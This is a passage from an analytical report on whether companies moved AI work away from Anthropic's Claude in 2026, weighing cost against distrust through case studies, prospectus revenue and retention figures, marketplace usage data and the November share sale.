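By Cursor's estimate, building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the whole job, and $1,339 when Cursor split the work between its own Composer model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example.

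### Companies that moved work in 2026

The clearest public accounts come from companies rather than individual researchers. The Next Web and Constantin describe most of the cases below, drawing largely on the Journal and Bloomberg. The last case comes from *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026).

| Company | Work moved | Work kept on Claude | Reason given |
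|---|---|---|---|
| Telnyx | Running 1,400 agents, to Z.ai models | Planning, with Fable | Cost after Anthropic's change to subscriptions |
| Harvey | Legal work, to its own models built on GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 | The hardest tasks | Cost |
| Coinbase | Some staff use, to Kimi and GLM | Not stated | Cost |
| DoorDash | "Lower-level work", to Kimi | Not stated | Better quality at a lower cost |
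| Decagon | 80% of customer queries, to its own models | Not stated | Cost |
| SmartBear | None yet; testing open-weight models | Not stated | Cost, speed and the risk of a laboratory competing with it |

Harvey had the most urgent reason to switch. Its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, after an update to its agents led customers to use them much more. By then it was spending $150 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue. The margin became positive again after Harvey released its K3-based model in August and made other changes to how it used AI. It is not publicly known how much of the recovery came from the new model. At an investor forum, Anthropic showed a slide about startups that build their own models and pointed out that Harvey still needed Opus for its hardest tasks.

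Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by pushing staff towards Chinese models. The Information had described spending only as flat. Other companies were earlier in the process. Abridge, which makes AI software for doctors, was building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights, and the finance company Ramp was considering training a model for the first time.

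A company can also save money because it is able to switch vendors, even if it stays. Marty Kausas, chief executive of the customer support company Pylon, told the Journal that he saw "zero loyalty" among customers. He estimated that one AI vendor had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens that year. A customer with offers like that may pay far less than list price without moving any of its work to another model.

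### Price or distrust

These companies mostly talked about money. The timing supports them, since the search for cheaper models began before several of the events that critics in the Journal's article complained about. On 29 May, Axios reported that the use of open models at Factory had tripled in a month relative to closed ones. Anthropic did not release Fable 5, with its hidden limits and 30-day storage, until 9 June. On 15 July, nearly two weeks before the Journal's article on the backlash, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Ruwitch, 2026) described the switch as a way to cut costs. Claude Design came out in April, so timing alone can't rule it out as a cause.

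Telnyx still uses Fable to plan what its agents do, and Harvey still sends Anthropic its hardest legal tasks, although Anthropic sells a competing legal tool. A company that feared Anthropic would copy its business would more naturally send Claude the routine jobs and keep its most revealing work away from it. Telnyx and Harvey did the opposite, which makes sense if they were mainly trying to save money.

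Distrust was one reason SmartBear, a software company, considered switching. Fitz Nowlan, who leads its AI work, told Kulp that open-weight models would offer lower costs and faster answers, and would avoid the risk of an AI lab creating a competing product. He said SmartBear would start moving requests to them if the costs and benefits justified it. His concern about competition applies to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic.

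For some customers, price and distrust are hard to separate. Grinberg said Factory's customers were "really scared" of committing to one vendor because they feared "price gouging" later. Factory benefits from that fear because it sells a way to use several vendors, but Telnyx's experience shows that the fear was reasonable. Telnyx left because a change in Anthropic's rules raised its costs. A customer in that position might give reporters either price or distrust as its reason for leaving.

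## Whether customers left Anthropic between July and December 2026

If distrust was driving customers away from Anthropic, its results for the second half of 2026 should have shown it. The company had to publish its results up to September before it could sell shares. Growth slowed sharply in the quarter that included the Journal's article, although revenue still reached a record high.

### Revenue before and after the article

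Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and added results for July to September in an amendment on 2 November. The quarterly figures below come from Sacra and from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full year's revenue minus revenue for the first nine months, and the last three columns are calculated.

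| Quarter | Revenue | Annualised (revenue × 4) | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

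A company can't more than double every quarter for long, so Anthropic's percentage growth was bound to fall. But Anthropic also added fewer dollars in the summer than in the spring, which its size alone doesn't explain. Still, 47% was about the same growth rate as at the end of 2025, on a base eight times as large, so the spring may have been the exception.

Estimates for single dates also show growth slowing. The broker InterCapital put annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion in late May. Sacra estimates it at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. These figures imply growth of 38% in the two months or so from late May to July, and 23% in about three months from July to the end of October. Anthropic left its own October figure blank in the amendment of 2 November.

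The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that, before Fable 5, Anthropic was telling investors its annualised revenue would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, and that it expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter. These forecasts give a rough idea of what the company expected without a backlash. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and Sacra estimates that it easily passed the July target. This is only mild evidence that the complaints did no damage, because companies like to give investors targets they can beat.

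### How lost customers can hide behind growth

Rising revenue doesn't show that nobody left. The change in a company's revenue from one quarter to the next has three parts:

change in revenue = revenue from new customers + growth in existing accounts − revenue lost

In the made-up example below, two companies each start with $100 of revenue and grow by 47%, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

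| | Nobody leaves | A fifth of the business leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first quarter | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue lost | $0 | −$20 |
| Growth in the remaining accounts | +$30 | +$44 |
| New customers | +$17 | +$23 |
| Revenue in the second quarter | $147 | $147 |

The second company has lost a fifth of its business in three months, but its total is the same. A fifth of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would have been $2.3 billion.

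Most losses are also partial. Harvey, for example, kept sending Claude its hardest tasks, so it would still count as a customer. If its remaining requests grew quickly enough, its bill could have gone up.

A gross retention rate, which counts losses and ignores growth, would come closest to showing whether customers left, but the published accounts of the prospectus give only a net rate.

### Customer numbers and retention

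Rijo reported that on 30 September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 of them had each brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. Half of the Fortune 500 were paying the company $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26% of revenue.

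Departures show up late in these counts. A company that spent $2 million between October and July and then cancelled would still be counted among the 1,900 at the end of September.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. By the usual definition, this means that for every $100 customers paid a year earlier, the same group now paid $900, counting those who had left as paying nothing. Many customers could still have left. If customers responsible for a third of the original spending had gone, the others would have needed to increase theirs about thirteenfold, which is possible in a year when some companies' use of AI rose twentyfold. Only two of the twelve months the figure covers came after the Journal's article.

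*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from fees based on use, and that many customers could cut back or leave with little or no notice. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can often switch to another company's model without changing suppliers. So if a large share of customers had stopped using Claude in late July or August, third-quarter revenue would probably have been much lower.

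Some customers were making longer commitments. According to Sacra, contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Anthropic offers lower token prices in return for these commitments, so a customer might sign one for the discount, though it would be unwise to do so if it planned to leave.

Anthropic also loses revenue when it bans customers it distrusts, so not every lost customer is a disappointed one. It estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reported that some outside experts think much of this was distillation.

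### Slower growth among the largest customers

The strongest sign of a shift away from Claude is the fall in the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from its five largest customers. They supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, according to Sacra. That implies a share of about 29% in the first half.

If that share was the same in both of the first two quarters, the five spent roughly $3.4 billion in the second quarter and $3.6 billion in the third, an increase of about 6%, while everyone else's spending rose by more than 60%. The exact growth rate is uncertain because the published shares are rounded and may already have been falling in the spring. But the five's spending could have grown as fast as Anthropic's total revenue only if they had supplied more than 40% of that revenue in the first quarter. That is unlikely, since Anthropic's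 two largest customers together supplied 24% in 2025.

So spending by the largest customers very probably slowed much more than spending by the rest. They also had the most to gain from moving work elsewhere, and the engineers to do it. Larger discounts could explain some of the difference, because a customer that uses more tokens at a lower price may pay about the same.

Anthropic hasn't named these customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), 量子位's Chinese article on the prospectus, says some investors had guessed that the top two in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both let their users choose among several companies' models, and Cursor was promoting its own. If the guess is right and both were still among the top five in 2026, some slowdown would be expected even without new distrust.

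### Why growth slowed

Anthropic's lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. These figures cover only Anthropic's own price cuts, not work that customers moved to cheaper competitors.

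In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mostly blamed the quality of the models. He wrote that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. Of the four complaints the Journal reported, he listed only the 30-day storage of data sent to Fable, which he said Anthropic discusses in the prospectus.

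His explanation fits how Anthropic earns its money. Azhar (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of the company's current revenue came from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently change models often, and each time they can compare Claude with its competitors. A few disappointing releases could therefore slow growth within months, even among customers who trusted Anthropic completely.

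Cost was another likely reason. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in early June that companies might cut their AI spending as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" from their AI investments. A customer that cuts its AI budget can reduce Anthropic's revenue without switching to a competitor.

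Demand doesn't seem to have collapsed. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing that it rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. This spending was the main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay extra for more computers if many of those it had were idle. But it also uses computing for research, so the spending doesn't prove that customers needed all of it.

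### What Anthropic told investors about its reputation

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits end. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also warned that it might have to lower its token prices.

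These warnings are weak evidence that customers had left. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages to risks, and companies list anything that might go wrong partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding it. The reputational warning is also about a fight with the government, which won Anthropic some customers and lost it others.

### Usage figures from outside Anthropic

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. In the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third there by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra. These rankings are weak evidence that customers left Anthropic, for several reasons.

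A ranking from a marketplace that sells many models overstates switching, because the marketplace attracts developers who want to switch. They can try a new model by changing a line or two of code. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon, under a contract and after a security review, doesn't appear in the ranking. The ranking is also by model, so it splits Anthropic's customers among Opus, Fable and the company's other models.

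Token volume is also a poor guide to revenue. At July's output prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have to produce about 29 times as many tokens as Opus 5 to bring in the same revenue. OpenRouter cautions that token volume doesn't directly correspond to requests, users or spending.

Installation counts for coding tools are even harder to interpret. Liu's May newspaper column, *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, reported that weekly installs of Claude Code fell from about 12 million to 7 million in one week, while those of OpenAI's Codex jumped from 6 million to 86 million. People don't change their habits that quickly, and an install count can include automatic updates and repeated downloads by company servers. It also doesn't show whether anyone used the program afterwards. Liu acknowledged that accounting methods had influenced the figures.

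Spending is a better measure than tokens or installs because it gives more weight to a large contract than to an experiment. Menlo Ventures has estimated Anthropic's share of API spending, but its estimate covers 2025, so it can't show what happened after July 2026.

Liu's column is more useful on motives. The chief technology officer of a large financial institution told him they feared Claude would "devour all of us". The institution was beginning to consider alternatives because it thought Anthropic was hypocritical to present itself as the ethical AI company. Liu's own startup had begun using GPT and Gemini alongside Claude, mainly because its customers complained that its AI agents were slow and inconsistent. Neither company had stopped using Claude.

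### Meta, Microsoft and other large customers

In October, Meta and Microsoft both set out to reduce their employees' use of Claude. They wanted to rely less on other companies' AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026).

Microsoft and Meta had good reasons to act even if they trusted Anthropic, because both have their own AI. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistants, and Meta released a closed frontier model that same month. Companies can save money and find weaknesses sooner by having staff use their own products. It would also be awkward for Microsoft to sell Copilot to other companies while its own engineers preferred Claude.

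Distrust may still have influenced Microsoft, which reportedly told its employees in June not to use Fable 5 because of the storage rule. But Microsoft can restrict what its employees use and continue to sell Claude to its cloud customers. Whatever the two companies cut in October would affect Anthropic's fourth quarter, so the published results can't show how much the cuts mattered.

Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, is a clearer case of a customer reacting to competition. It moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cites. Unlike most companies that moved work that year, Spellbook chose another frontier lab over a cheap open-weight model. It apparently minded OpenAI's stake in Harvey less than direct competition from Anthropic.

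Other large companies adopted Claude. Salesforce made it the default model in Slack in August. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC is using it internally and in its client work, according to Sacra. These announcements show that large companies were still willing to rely on Anthropic, but not how many of Deloitte's employees use Claude.

The banks that objected to 30-day storage negotiated better terms, so their complaint needn't have cost Anthropic a lasting customer.

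### The share sale of 19 November

Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion, a third more than the planned sale would have raised at the middle of its price range.

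The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion. Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that they had fallen below the offer price within a week. Nolan wrote on 28 November that the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. By 4 December, however, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

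Customers' trust can't have changed enough in two weeks to explain these swings. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so its value fell by more than $250 billion and then rose by more than $600 billion. Investors were trying to value profits many years away, at a company that had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Small changes in their expectations can move the price a great deal.

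The sale does show that investors who bought at $83 accepted the risk that customers might leave, but didn't expect them to leave in large numbers. These investors had access to the prospectus, which included the slower third quarter. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures told Fried that the case against Anthropic included its computing commitments and the lack of any guarantee that customers would stay loyal.

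Anthropic's share price can also be high while customers distrust the company, because some of what they complain about appeals to shareholders. A new Anthropic product that application builders see as a threat may look to investors like another market the company can enter. If customers resent Anthropic but can't find a model they like as much, it can keep its prices high. Even owners can benefit from the company without admiring it. In May, a senior executive at a venture capital firm with a large stake in Anthropic told Liu that they "cannot stand Anthropic's hypocrisy".
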